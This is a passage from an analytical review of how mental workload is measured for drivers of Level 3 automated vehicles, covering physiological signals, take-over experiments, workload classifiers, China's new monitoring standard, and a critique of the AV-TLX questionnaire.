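| Heart rate variability | Falls | Changes in breathing, posture or vibration |
| Skin conductance | Rises, with more frequent brief responses | Stress, discomfort, movement of the sensor |
| Breathing | Becomes faster | Speaking, stress |
| Pupil size | Widens | Dimmer light, emotion |
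| Gaze | Moves in smaller jumps | Looking at a screen, a change in the traffic |
| Electrical brain activity | More theta at the front, less alpha | Movement; alpha also changes with sleepiness |
| Blood oxygen at the front of the brain | Rises | Blood flow in the scalp, poor sensor contact |

Sleepiness can also hide the effect of workload. Heart rate often falls during a long, dull drive, so a driver who is struggling to stay awake may have an unremarkable heart rate.

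Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. A common measure, RMSSD, takes the differences between successive gaps, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. If four gaps last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 50, and RMSSD is about 54 milliseconds. If the gaps are 800, 810, 795 and 805 milliseconds, RMSSD is about 12 milliseconds. The heart rate is nearly the same in both cases (73 and 75 beats a minute), but the lower RMSSD in the second would suggest more mental effort.

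Breathing makes heart rate variability harder to interpret as a measure of workload because the heart speeds up and slows down with each breath. Talking changes a driver's breathing, and therefore heart rate variability, whether or not the conversation takes much thought.

Skin conductance has a slow component, the general level, and a fast component, made up of brief responses. These responses occur one to five times a minute at rest and more than 20 times a minute during high arousal, according to Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2021) in *Classification of Drivers' Workload Using Physiological Signals in Conditional Automation*. The fast component is more useful for timing a short event such as a take-over.

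Studies often disagree because so many other factors affect these signals. Sriranga, Lu and Birrell (2023) reviewed 32 driving studies in *A Systematic Review of In-Vehicle Physiological Indices and Sensor Technology* and found mixed results for heart rate and heart rate variability. Breathing rate showed little or no effect in most of the studies that recorded it. Four teams found heart rate variability measures such as RMSSD more sensitive than measures that separate slow and fast rhythms in the heartbeat, while three found no effect with the RMSSD-type measures and got better results by separating the rhythms. There are more than a dozen ways to calculate heart rate variability, so a researcher who tries them all is fairly likely to find a significant result by chance.

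### Car-following and take-overs

In the doctoral thesis *A Psychophysiological Insight into Driver State During Highly Automated Driving* (University of Leeds, 2022), Radhakrishnan compared several signals in the same situations. In a driving simulator, one group had Level 2 duties and another Level 3. The automated car followed another vehicle at a short or long time headway, and drivers later took over. One study used heart and skin recordings, and a second, with a very similar design, used pupil size and gaze. Drivers also rated their workload in both studies.

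Workload appeared higher when drivers did a non-driving task, when the car followed closely behind another, and during take-overs. Heart and skin signals reflected changes in workload, and pupil size and drivers' ratings gave similar results. Brief skin responses were the most sensitive to short-term changes. In the overall conclusions, Radhakrishnan describes pupil size as matching the ratings but does not say the same of gaze.

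For the take-overs, Radhakrishnan compared the rate of brief skin responses and the ratings, but not heart rate variability. Leaving it out makes sense because guidelines recommend recording heartbeats for at least five minutes to calculate RMSSD, a measure of that variability. Some researchers consider 30 seconds enough, but even that is much longer than most take-overs.

These findings are more convincing than a change in one signal would be, because different measures agree. The effect of the non-driving task is harder to interpret because Radhakrishnan tested it by comparing the two groups, which had different people and different duties. Either difference could have contributed to the result.

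Discomfort may also explain the finding about close following. In an earlier experiment for the same thesis, brief skin responses also reflected discomfort, which increased on narrower roads and with stronger acceleration forces. A car that follows too closely may make its driver uneasy without requiring much thought, and this would produce a similar skin response. The workload ratings make discomfort alone a less likely explanation, but uneasy drivers may also rate their workload higher.

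### When context dominates the driving but not the signals

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tested whether the hazard or the driver's previous activity affects a take-over more. Their 38 participants each took over six times in a simulator. In half of the take-overs, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped, and in the other half, a stationary vehicle blocked the left lane. Before each take-over, participants had no task, held a conversation, or did a memory task of recalling the item two places back. They filled in the NASA-TLX after every take-over, once the car had stopped.

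| Measure | Effect of the hazard | Effect of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first using the controls to clearing the hazard | 15.1 s for the pedestrian, 8.6 s for the vehicle (no task) | None |
| Workload ratings | None | Lower mental demand, effort and frustration after the memory task |
| Number of brief skin responses | None | Fewer with either task |
| Brief skin responses per minute | None | None |
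| Heart rate variability | None | None |
| Blood oxygen at the front of the brain | None without a task | Lower in two of the four combinations of task and hazard |

("None" means no statistically significant effect in the main analysis.)

The "context" in the title is the hazard, which was the main influence on how people drove but not on their physiological signals. A driver has to slow down and keep watching a pedestrian who might move again, but only has to pass a stationary vehicle, so the longer manoeuvre around the pedestrian reflects what the situation required. A researcher who used the manoeuvre's duration to measure workload would conclude that the pedestrian was more demanding, but participants didn't rate it that way.

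The order of the hazards was not fully random, and the pedestrian consistently came earlier, so practice may explain part of the difference in driving. Azimi and colleagues also appear to have taken their heart and skin measures from the automated stretch before the take-over. If so, the hazard had little chance to affect those measures.

The team expected the memory task to raise workload, but participants rated mental demand about 1.3 points lower after it than after no task. One explanation is that watching an automated car and waiting for something to go wrong is demanding, and that a task gives the driver something specific to do. The team also suggest that participants may have neglected the tasks and watched the road instead. The first explanation fits earlier evidence that monitoring takes effort, and it is a reason not to treat the no-task condition as rest.

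The physiological signals provide weaker support for this explanation than the paper suggests. Before the pedestrian take-over, participants had about 4.9 brief skin responses with no task and 2.0 with the memory task, but the rate per minute did not differ significantly. Dividing the counts by the rates suggests that the recordings with no task lasted about twice as long as those with the memory task. The other skin measure that differed, a running total of activity, would also increase with recording length. The tasks may therefore have had no effect on skin activity.

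The heart recordings have a different problem. Average RMSSD was around 195 milliseconds, several times what one would expect from healthy adults. The team discarded a recording only if successive gaps between beats differed by more than 2.5 seconds. If a wrist sensor misses one beat in a minute of perfectly even beats 800 milliseconds apart, one gap doubles to 1,600 milliseconds and RMSSD rises from zero to about 130. That recording would pass the team's check, so the lack of an effect on heart rate variability is not very informative.

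The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the lower blood oxygen in the brain recordings. In the results, the team suggest that it was lower because driving and the task competed for the brain's limited capacity, which would mean that the combined load was high. In the discussion, they treat the same reduction as a sign that the task made the drive less demanding. If either a rise or a fall in a signal can indicate high workload, the signal alone can't show which condition was harder.

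### Why measures of the same drive disagree

Drivers' ratings reflect how hard the drive felt, and detection responses reflect how quickly the driver could respond to something else at that moment. Most bodily signals reflect arousal, which rises with effort but also with worry or excitement.

These measures can conflict even when each is accurate, as they probably did for texting in Müller's experiment.

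Measures also disagree because they cover different periods. A five-minute average of heart rate variability, like a rating of the whole ride, may barely change in response to a ten-second take-over that produces a clear skin conductance response. Unless researchers match the periods, they may be comparing the take-over with the quiet ride before it.

Very high demand can also lower a physiological signal. Meteier and colleagues describe a driving experiment in which a harder listening task had no effect on skin conductance. Other researchers later suggested that some participants had given up when the task became too hard. If a driver stops trying, arousal may fall just when the task exceeds the driver's capacity.

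Physiological signals are sometimes less sensitive than questionnaires. In one road study reviewed by Sriranga and colleagues, apparently the Tesla experiment by Stapel's team, heart measures did not change significantly with traffic or the use of automation, although experienced users rated automated driving as easier. The heart results don't show that workload stayed the same, because the sensor may have been too noisy or the change too small to detect.

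A claim that a factor "raises workload" is incomplete without the measure, the part of the trip and the comparison. If only heart rate or skin conductance rises, the evidence supports the narrower claim that the factor raises arousal. This applies to non-driving tasks in the meta-analysis by Coyne's team and to heavy traffic in Du's experiment. Radhakrishnan's results for take-overs are stronger evidence of workload, because drivers' ratings also supported them.

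Agreement between measures is most convincing when they have different weaknesses. Heart rate and skin conductance both respond to stress, so if they rise together, stress could explain both. If drivers rate mental demand higher and also respond more slowly to a buzzer, that is harder to explain without workload, especially if their hands are free and they aren't sleepy. Researchers should choose their main measure before the experiment. Otherwise, with a questionnaire, a response test and several bodily signals to choose from, they can usually find one that supports their theory.

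Disagreement between measures can also be informative. The Tesla owners' slow responses and the weak brain responses on the test track were worth explaining because they did not match the drivers' ratings. Averaging the measures into one score would have hidden both mismatches.

### Classifying a driver's workload automatically

A car could combine several signals and use a computer program to classify its driver's workload as high or low. Meteier's team tested this with 90 people, mostly students, who rode in a simulated Level 3 car for 20 minutes. Half counted backwards aloud from 3,645 in steps of two, and the rest had no task. Each person received six take-over requests, two of which were false alarms.

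The researchers recorded heart activity, skin conductance and breathing. From these they calculated 61 indicators, such as average heart rate, and how much each had changed from a five-minute resting ride. They trained three kinds of classifier to predict which group a driver belonged to. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

Using the full 20-minute recording and a single type of signal, the best classifier was right 73% of the time with skin conductance, 88% with breathing and 89% with heart signals. Combining heart and breathing signals raised this to 94%. The team also divided the ride into shorter recordings.

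| Length of recording | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 95% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 2 minutes | 90% |
| 1 minute | 89% |
| 30 seconds | 84% |

The 95% result for four-minute recordings may not apply to new drivers. Each driver contributed five such recordings. The team split the data into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, but they don't mention keeping each driver's recordings in the same part. If they didn't, the classifier would usually have been trained on other recordings of the person it was being tested on. Each driver stayed in one group throughout, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising a driver's usual heartbeat or breathing.

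The 94% result comes from a better test, since each driver contributed only one recording and the test drivers were new. It is probably still somewhat too high, because the team appear to have chosen the most useful indicators from the full data, including the test drivers, and they reported the settings that performed best. They started with 122 indicators (the 61 and their changes from rest), of which about six would look useful by chance.

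It is also unclear whether the classifier detected workload or speech. One group counted aloud, which changes breathing, while the other was mostly silent. Meteier and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to workload from a continuous spoken task. A driver silently reading a difficult contract might have equally high workload but be classified as having no task.

The drivers' ratings add to this doubt. On a scale from 0 to 10, the counting group rated their workload at 4.6 and the other group at 3.9, with a lot of overlap. A rough calculation from this difference suggests that the overall ratings could sort only about 62% of drivers into the correct group. Ratings of mental demand alone could sort about 81%. The classifier did better than either, which would be expected if it was partly detecting speech, but could also mean that people use rating scales inconsistently.

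*Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026) shows that the field is still far from a reliable system for detecting driver states. The review covers 85 studies on detecting states such as distraction, drowsiness and high workload, only 12 of which directly involved Level 3 automation. Researchers defined the states inconsistently, and Wu's team found a high risk of bias in how 22 studies established the driver's true state. This is a particular problem for workload, because there is no independent way to check the label "high workload". A classifier learns to predict the questionnaire scores or experimental conditions used as labels, which may not match the driver's actual workload.

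Accuracy figures can also mislead. If a driver is overloaded for 5% of a trip, a system that always reports normal workload is right 95% of the time and misses every overload. To reveal this, researchers have to report sensitivity, the share of overloaded moments that the system detects, but only 24 of the 85 studies did.

Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between physiological sensors and cameras. Physiological sensors provide more information about the driver's internal state, but drivers may not want to wear them and the signals take longer to process. Cameras are more practical and can track the eyes and head continuously, but they perform worse in poor light, when something covers the face or when the driver turns away. One system for detecting where a driver was looking was 73% to 83% accurate, depending on the time of day and whether the driver wore glasses. Combining sensors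 can help, but the car then has to synchronise the signals and process more data in the short time available for a take-over.

### What China's new standard requires

Regulators have so far focused on whether the driver is available. According to TechNode, GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. 唐 and 周 (2026) reported in *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires Level 3 systems to monitor the driver's ability to take over. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking.

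Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, explained the monitoring requirement to 唐 (2026) in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*. The car must check that the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt. It must also judge the driver's ability from at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, and each judgement must take no more than 30 seconds. Manufacturers must tell users what the system can't do and how their role changes, according to the Beijing Business Today article *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (2026).

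Sun's account does not require the car to measure mental workload or keep it within a set range. The two indicators he mentions would identify a driver who has fallen asleep or is looking down. They would miss a driver who is sitting upright with her eyes open while working through a difficult calculation. They could also flag someone glancing down at a simple message, whose workload is low. They would detect underload only once it had made the driver drowsy enough to close her eyes or let her head drop.

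Sun gives closed eyes and a lowered head only as examples, so a manufacturer could presumably add a workload classifier. Existing classifiers don't seem accurate enough to base warnings on. With 30-second recordings, the classifier from Meteier's team was right 84% of the time. At that accuracy, a car that made a judgement every 30 seconds would get about 19 of its 120 judgements wrong each hour. Some errors would be missed overloads and others false alarms, which would interrupt the driver and could add to workload.

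## How reviews and experts group the factors

Dozens of factors can change a Level 3 driver's workload. The systematic review of situation awareness during take-overs found 23 influences on awareness alone. Researchers group the factors into categories because no experiment can vary all of them and few drivers would answer a question about each one after every trip.

A useful set of categories covers every important factor, puts each factor in only one category, and uses headings that someone can rate. For example, a driver who spent the whole ride nervously watching the road could get a low score on a questionnaire with no category for monitoring. The heading "Driver state" can't be rated unless it specifies whether it means sleepiness, stress or something else.

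Overlapping categories count the same problem twice. Suppose a questionnaire averages five categories, and a driver rates time pressure at 80 and the other four at 20. The average is 32. If a second category also measures time pressure, the driver rates it at 80 too, and the average rises to 44 for the same drive.

Categories also help to explain a workload score. The review *Mental workload and driving* (Paxion, Galy and Berthelon, 2014) lists seven criteria for judging workload questionnaires for drivers. One is diagnosticity, the ability to identify what caused a change in workload. A car maker can't tell from an overall score of 60 whether to change the warning, the display or the seat.

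### Grouping by source

Reviews most often group the factors by source. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), who reviewed research on driver workload in general, divide the factors into intrinsic ones, such as age, temperament and driving experience, and external ones, such as vehicles, roads, tasks and environments.

A review of Level 3 take-overs, *Analysis of Influencing Factors of Level 3 Automated Vehicle Takeover* (2024), uses three groups:

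- human factors: non-driving tasks, sitting posture, age, fatigue, alcohol and trust
- traffic environment: traffic density, the shape of the road and the weather
- automated driving system: how the car communicates with the driver, and whether it hands over control all at once or shares it for a while

The reviewers searched five databases, followed up citations and included only peer-reviewed journal articles. However, they were looking for factors that affect how well drivers take over, which may differ from those that affect workload. For example, alcohol is on their list because it slows take-overs, but a drunk driver may not find the take-over demanding.

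Grouping factors by source is practical because it shows who could act on a factor. A car maker, for example, can redesign a warning but can't change the weather. Researchers can also record many of these factors, such as age or traffic density, without asking drivers how they felt.

Some factors fit more than one group. Ma's team count tasks as external, while the 2024 review puts non-driving tasks under human factors. Both choices can be defended, because an email comes from outside the driver but the driver decides to answer it. The 2024 review also treats trust as a human factor, but in the experiment by Ebinger's team, trust fell when the car swerved and recovered when the car drove well.

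Factors from different groups can also change each other's effects. The 2024 review describes an experiment by Borojeni and colleagues in which drivers responded 5.8% faster to a very urgent take-over request than to a less urgent one on a straight road, but 7.4% more slowly on winding roads. Listing urgency under the system and bends under the environment hides this interaction. Hart and Staveland argued more generally in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* in 1988 that workload arises from the task, the circumstances and the person together.

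### Grouping by type of load

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed to explain learning, asks why a load exists. Galy, Paxion and Berthelon (2017), in *Measuring mental workload with the NASA-TLX needs to examine each dimension*, applied it to driving. The theory has three types of load:

- Intrinsic load comes from the task itself. A driver who takes over before roadworks has to find a gap in the next lane, however good the car's warning is.
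- Extraneous load comes from the circumstances in which the person does the task. Galy's team give time pressure, background noise and the organisation of work as examples.
- Germane load comes from building and applying strategies. An experienced driver may have a routine for checking mirrors before changing lanes, and using it takes some capacity but improves the result.

Cognitive load theory uses "intrinsic" for load that comes from the task, while Ma's team use it for characteristics of the driver, such as age.

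This scheme is useful to designers because it separates load worth removing from load that has to stay. A confusing display adds extraneous load and needs fixing. Checking the next lane is part of taking over, and a design that made drivers skip it would lower workload but cause crashes.

At Level 3, load is hard to classify as intrinsic or extraneous because the driver's task changes. A hard email creates intrinsic load while the task is answering email. When the take-over request comes, the task becomes driving, and within a second or two any lingering thoughts about the email become extraneous load.

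Galy's team tested the theory with 45 drivers in a simulator without automation. Each drove a straight empty road, a road with gentle bends, and a road with sharper bends and traffic. On each road, pedestrians stepped out about 2.7 seconds ahead of the car, and drivers later rated their workload in those moments on the NASA-TLX. Before driving, they rated how alert and tense they felt.

Drivers gave higher ratings of mental, physical and time demand on more complex roads, though complexity explained only about 15% of the variation in mental demand and 6% in time demand. Frustration depended on how tense drivers had been before they set off. Effort rose with mental demand among drivers who had started with low alertness, but not significantly among alert drivers. It was not directly related to complexity.

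Galy and colleagues conclude that the scales measure different kinds of thing: mental, physical and time demand describe the situation, while effort describes how hard a particular driver has to work in it on a particular day. They consider only effort to be part of mental workload. This matches the definition of workload as demand divided by capacity.

The experiment gives less support to the distinction between intrinsic and extraneous load. The complex road had both sharper bends and more traffic, and Galy's team treat complexity as a cause of both types of load, so they couldn't show that drivers can tell the two apart. They suggest adapting a questionnaire that education researchers developed to measure the types separately. Until someone does this for Level 3, the theory is more useful for thinking about a design than for scoring the workload it creates.

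### Grouping by felt demand

Questionnaires usually group workload by how it feels. According to NASA's manual, three of the NASA-TLX scales (mental, physical and time demand) concern what the task imposes on a person, and the other three (effort, frustration and performance) concern how the person interacts with the task.

To choose these scales, Hart and Staveland collected ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to flight simulations, and examined how the ratings varied with task difficulty and with people's overall sense of workload. An earlier version of the questionnaire had nine scales. According to the manual, nine were too many for practical use, some (such as fatigue) proved irrelevant to workload, and others (such as stress and frustration) duplicated each other.

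In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) are more critical. They point out that the developers decided in advance to use at most six scales, to keep the questionnaire short, and so may have left out factors that matter. They also object that the candidate factors came from earlier literature and not from a theory of attention. Both criticisms seem fair, but the developers did test their candidates on many tasks before discarding any.

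The Driving Activity Load Index (DALI) adapts the NASA-TLX to driving. Researchers usually date it to 2008, when Annie Pauzié published a standard description, although she had used it to evaluate a navigation system in 1994. Pauzié, Manzano and Dapzol explain in *Driver's Behavior and Workload Assessment for New In-Vehicle Technologies Design* why the original scales needed changing. The physical demand scale is of little use for modern cars, which are easy to steer. The mental demand scale combines looking with thinking, and a designer would want to know which is the problem. Researchers can measure performance directly, and drivers' opinions of their own performance partly reflect their self-esteem.

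To replace these scales, Pauzié's team asked experts on driving which factors cause workload when a car has a device such as a phone or navigation system. The result was six scales:

- effort of attention
- visual demand
- auditory demand
- time demand
- interference, meaning how much another task disturbs the driving
- situational stress

In one test on real roads, the team added a scale for tactile demand because the car's seat vibrated.

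That test shows why separate scales are useful. Drivers who had to memorise a route from a paper map had a high overall workload but very low auditory demand, so a designer could rule out sound as the cause. However, Pauzié and colleagues describe attention, time demand and stress as all reflecting how demanding the task is overall, so these three of the six scales may partly repeat the overall score.

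DALI's interference scale fits Level 3 badly, because a non-driving task has no driving to disturb until the take-over request comes.

Multiple resource theory offers another way to group felt demands. Paxion and colleagues describe the Workload Profile, in which people estimate how much of their attention a task took in each of eight areas, such as visual processing, spatial processing and speech. This would suit studying which non-driving tasks conflict with driving. However, Babaei's team used a computer task to test another questionnaire based on the same theory, along with the NASA-TLX. They found little evidence that the two measured the same thing, or that either was sensitive to the differences designers care about.

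### The literature search behind the AV-TLX

In *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025), Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues set out to make a questionnaire that covers what is new about Level 3, such as take-over requests. They began by looking for every factor that might affect workload in an automated vehicle.

The review team searched Scopus and Web of Science and read the first ten pages of Google Scholar results. One member screened the papers by title and abstract, and the team then read the most relevant ones in full. They chose a narrative review, which has no fixed rules for including studies, because they thought a systematic review would tie them to a narrow question.

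Loose inclusion rules are reasonable for making a list, because a factor that only one paper mentions may still deserve a question, and strict rules might have excluded it. Screening by one person is riskier. Many take-over experiments include a workload rating without mentioning it in the abstract, and a second reader might have kept some papers that the first rejected.

More importantly, the preprint doesn't report how many papers the team found or read, or how strong the evidence for each factor was. A reader can't tell from the final list which factors are well established, because it includes both the time available for a take-over, which several experiments have varied, and the presence of an emergency stop button, for which the preprint cites no workload study. The abstract of the published version, *AV-TLX for Measuring (Mental) Workload While Driving Avs* (Mosaferchi, Villecco and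 Naddeo, 2025), summarises the same steps and doesn't give the number of papers either.

### From nine categories to eight

Mosaferchi's team considered sorting their list of factors according to a theory, such as cognitive load theory, or according to existing questionnaires. They chose the questionnaires because researchers value the NASA-TLX and DALI and have used them widely. They combined scales from both and added new ones for factors that didn't fit, which gave them nine categories.

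Wide use is a practical reason for this choice because it makes new results easier to compare with old ones, but it is weaker evidence that the categories are right. Babaei and colleagues cite a suggestion that the NASA-TLX became popular partly because NASA published it, and then stayed popular because everyone else was using it.

The team then discussed the factors and categories in three sessions of one to two hours with seven experts invited through LinkedIn or by email. The group merged, dropped and added factors, and reduced the number of categories from nine to eight. The preprint doesn't list the original nine categories or describe how the group reduced them to eight.

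The table shows what each of the eight contains. The last column gives the closest scale in the older questionnaires.

| AV-TLX category | What it contains | Closest older scale |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | Discomfort when taking back control; cramped space for personal activities | Physical demand (NASA-TLX) |
| Frustration | Having a smaller role than the car; repeated take-over requests | Frustration (NASA-TLX) |
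| Personal performance | Managing personal activities and take-overs without strain | Performance (NASA-TLX) |
| Contextual stress | Bad weather, poor light and complex roads; long journeys; trust in the car's sensors | Situational stress (DALI) |
| Temporal demand | Having enough time to take over | Temporal demand (both) |
| Visual, vocal and tactile demand | Design of the displays; amount and clarity of information; voice messages; vibrations and other touch signals | Visual and auditory demand (DALI) |
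| High-level perceptual demand | How clearly the car explains its decisions; whether its driving style suits the driver | None |
| Safety concerns | Non-driving tasks in a limited space; an emergency stop button; low situation awareness at a take-over | None |

The AV-TLX omits two of the NASA-TLX's scales, mental demand and effort. But every question outside its physical category is about mental load or strain, such as whether having enough time to take over reduced the driver's mental load. The questionnaire therefore measures mental demand, and its categories mostly contain possible causes of it.

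The AV-TLX therefore mixes two schemes. Its headings look like the felt demands of the NASA-TLX, but much of their content could be listed as sources of workload, such as weather, displays and the car's driving style. Personal performance is a different case because how well someone manages a take-over is usually a result of workload, though the category is about managing one without strain.

The expert sessions were probably a good way to find missing factors and confusing labels, but they are less convincing as evidence that there are eight categories rather than six or ten. Seven volunteers talking together can influence each other, and the preprint doesn't describe their specialisms or how they settled disagreements. NASA also started from nine scales, but it had ratings from experiments to help decide which to cut. A simple check would be to give the same list of factors to another group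 of experts, have each expert sort it alone, and count how often they agree.

One category also appears under two names, "high-level perceptual demand" in the questionnaire and "high-level interaction" in the results. The second name fits better, since understanding why a car has changed lanes takes more than perception.

### The same six factors in each scheme

The next table places six factors in each scheme. The source column follows the 2024 take-over review, and the AV-TLX column follows the questionnaire. The other three columns are inferences from each scheme's definitions, because those schemes were not designed for Level 3.

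| Factor | Source | Type of load | NASA-TLX | DALI | AV-TLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-over time budget | Driving system, but with no heading of its own | Extraneous | Temporal demand | Temporal demand | Temporal demand |
| Monitoring | Human factors, but with no heading of its own | Intrinsic at Level 2, unclear at Level 3 | Mental demand, effort | Effort of attention, visual demand | None |
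| Trust | Human factors | No clear place | Frustration, which includes feeling insecure | Situational stress | Contextual stress |
| Situation awareness | Human factors, but with no heading of its own | Intrinsic when the driver has to rebuild it | Mental demand | Effort of attention | Safety concerns |
| Non-driving tasks | Human factors | Extraneous at the take-over | Depends on the task | Interference | Personal performance, safety concerns, physical demand |
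| Display design | Driving system | Extraneous | Mental demand | Visual and auditory demand | Visual, vocal and tactile demand |

Time budget and display design are the easiest factors to group. Both are features of the car that a designer can set, and drivers can say whether they had enough time or could read the screen. Trust and situation awareness are harder to group because they are states of the driver that other factors change. For example, a short time budget can leave a driver with poor situation awareness, so a driver who reports both problems may be describing one cause and its effect.

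Trust in the sensors seems out of place under contextual stress. Mosaferchi and colleagues don't explain why they put it there, but they may have been thinking that sensors detect the surroundings. Because trust can offset bad weather in the score, a driver who trusts the car in a snowstorm could get the same score for contextual stress as one who distrusts it on a sunny day, even though the first needs better weather and the second needs a more reliable car or a better explanation of it.

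Placing situation awareness under safety concerns makes more sense, since a driver who doesn't know what is alongside the car may crash. But the category also includes the emergency stop button and the cramped space for non-driving tasks. A designer who saw a high score would have to check the individual answers to find out whether drivers needed a more informative take-over request, a new button or a roomier cabin. Drivers may also be poor judges of their own awareness.

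Three AV-TLX categories concern non-driving tasks. One covers whether the driver can concentrate on them, and the other two cover the pressure on the body and the mental load of doing them in a limited space. A driver who is uncomfortable using a laptop behind the wheel might mark both of these, counting the same discomfort twice, which categories should prevent.

Questions about the take-over are spread even more widely, across six of the eight categories, so the categories are a poor guide to how demanding the take-over was compared with the automated drive before it. Mosaferchi's team deal with this by also labelling each question as about the take-over, the automated drive or both. For Level 3, this division by stage may well be more useful than the eight categories, because workload changes so much when the take-over request comes.

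The most important gap is monitoring. Mosaferchi and colleagues describe the driver's new role as passive supervision, yet none of their categories covers the effort of supervising. A Level 3 driver doesn't have to watch the road, but Ebinger's drivers monitored a great deal even on the sunny ride, when their trust was high. Drivers like these could agree that they trusted the sensors and still have worked quite hard at watching the road. The AV-TLX has no question that would measure this effort directly. Its question about trust covers it at most indirectly, because drivers who trust the sensors have less reason to check.

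## The AV-TLX questionnaire and its first test

The AV-TLX has 19 statements about a trip in a Level 3 car. The driver rates each one on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Seven statements apply to the take-over stage and 13 to the automated driving stage, with one counted in both. Researchers can report an overall score, eight category scores, or one score for each stage. Mosaferchi and colleagues also allow researchers to use only the statements for one stage.

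The table paraphrases one statement from each category. The last column gives the average scores of the 25 students in the first test.

| Category | Statements | Example | Stage | Average (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 2 | Taking back control was physically uncomfortable | Take-over | 2.96 |
| Frustration | 2 | Repeated take-over requests weighed on my mind | Take-over | 3.20 |
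| Personal performance | 2 | I could focus on my own activities without strain | Automated driving | 3.16 |
| Contextual stress | 3 | Bad weather, poor light or a complex road added to my load | Both | 3.30 |
| Temporal demand | 1 | Having enough time to take over eased my load | Take-over | 2.80 |
| Visual, vocal and tactile demand | 4 | The size, position and design of the displays added to my load | Automated driving | 3.29 |
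| High-level perceptual demand | 2 | The car drove the way I like, which eased my load | Automated driving | 3.24 |
| Safety concerns | 3 | I had lost track of the situation, so the take-over request was a heavy load | Take-over | 3.12 |

The overall score adds up all 19 answers, so categories with more statements count for more. The four statements about displays, voice and touch make up 21% of the score, while the single statement about having enough time to take over makes up 5%. Mosaferchi's team don't explain this weighting.

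### How nine experts judged the statements

The first draft had 23 statements. To check content validity, or how well the questions cover their subject, nine experts judged whether each statement was necessary, simple, relevant and clear. The team then cut the list to 19.

The content validity ratio compares the number of experts who consider a statement necessary with half the panel. The formula is (experts who agree − N/2) ÷ (N/2), where N is the size of the panel. With nine experts, the ratio is 0.78 if eight agree (3.5 ÷ 4.5), 1 if all nine agree and 0.56 if seven agree. Mosaferchi and colleagues report ratios above 0.78, which they presumably used as a cut-off. At least eight of the nine experts would then have considered each remaining statement necessary. The team also calculated a content validity index, usually the share of experts who rate a statement as relevant or clear, but they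 don't give its value.

Eight out of nine is strong agreement. If each expert had tossed a coin, at least eight would have approved a given statement only about 2% of the time. But a vote on existing statements is better for removing poor questions than for finding missing ones, such as a question about the effort of monitoring. It also can't show that drivers understand the statements or that their answers reflect workload.

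### Whether a high score means high workload

Some of the statements are complaints and others are favourable, so researchers have to reverse the answers to one set before adding up the total. On a seven-point scale, they subtract each of those answers from 8, so a 7 becomes a 1.

The published scoring key marks ten statements for reversal. Nine are complaints, such as the one about the displays. Reversing the complaints gives the highest totals to drivers who complained least, so a high score should mean low workload. However, Mosaferchi and colleagues treat a high score as high workload, describing an average of 3.17 as low to moderate. Students with higher AV-TLX scores also tended to have higher NASA-TLX scores, which would be unexpected if a high AV-TLX score meant low workload. The team probably reversed the favourable statements in their own analysis and published the key the wrong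 way round.

The tenth statement marked for reversal is favourable, describing the car's voice messages as well designed and the journey as undemanding, so it should not be reversed along with the complaints. Under the published key, a driver with the heaviest possible workload would score 25 instead of 19, and one with the lightest would score 127 instead of 133. The error has little effect on the total, but it can shift the average for displays, voice and touch by up to 1.5 points.

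The team also make a mistake when converting scores to a scale from 0 to 100. They divide 3.17 by 7 to get about 45 out of 100. But the lowest possible answer is 1, so a driver who reported no workload would score 14. The correct conversion is (3.17 − 1) ÷ 6, or 36 out of 100. If a high score meant low workload, as the key implies, the students' workload would instead be 64.

The take-over statements averaged 3.2, which becomes 37 out of 100 instead of 45 after the same correction. The team compare their figure of 45 with NASA-TLX ratings of 59 and 49 for take-overs in two earlier studies, and describe the second as similar. The correction widens the gap with that second study from four points to 12.

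### Fifteen minutes in a simulator

The participants were 16 men and 9 women from the University of Salerno, with an average age of 27. All were Italian, and only two had used an automated vehicle on real roads. All went through six stages in the same order in a driving simulator with three large screens. During the automated stages, they worked on a Rubik's cube puzzle on a tablet.

| Stage | Minutes | Who drove | Conditions | Warning before the take-over |
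|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Car | Busy motorway, sunny | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | Student | Same | – |
| 3 | 3 | Car | Congested motorway, night | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 1 | Student | Crowded tunnel, night | – |
| 5 | 4 | Car | Tunnels, busy roads and mountains, night and fog | 60 seconds |
| 6 | 2 | Student | Heavy traffic, night and fog | – |

Afterwards, the students moved to a comfortable chair, filled in the AV-TLX, answered a question about motion sickness, and then filled in the NASA-TLX.

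The students completed the questionnaire only once, at the end, so their ratings can't be compared across the three warnings. A student who had plenty of time with the 60-second warning but too little with the five-second one had to give a single answer about having enough time. Separate ratings would have helped but not isolated the effect of the warning, because the take-overs also differed in light, weather, road and prior practice.

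Azimi and colleagues avoided the first problem by collecting a rating after every take-over, so they could match each rating with the driver's behaviour. Researchers could use the AV-TLX's take-over statements in the same way, though the one about repeated requests makes little sense after a single take-over.

Some statements also don't seem to fit the session. One is about long journeys, but the drive lasted 15 minutes. Another is about an emergency stop button and a third is about touch signals, but the team's description mentions neither. The scale has no "does not apply" option, so a student who chose the midpoint instead would have added a medium workload for something that didn't happen.

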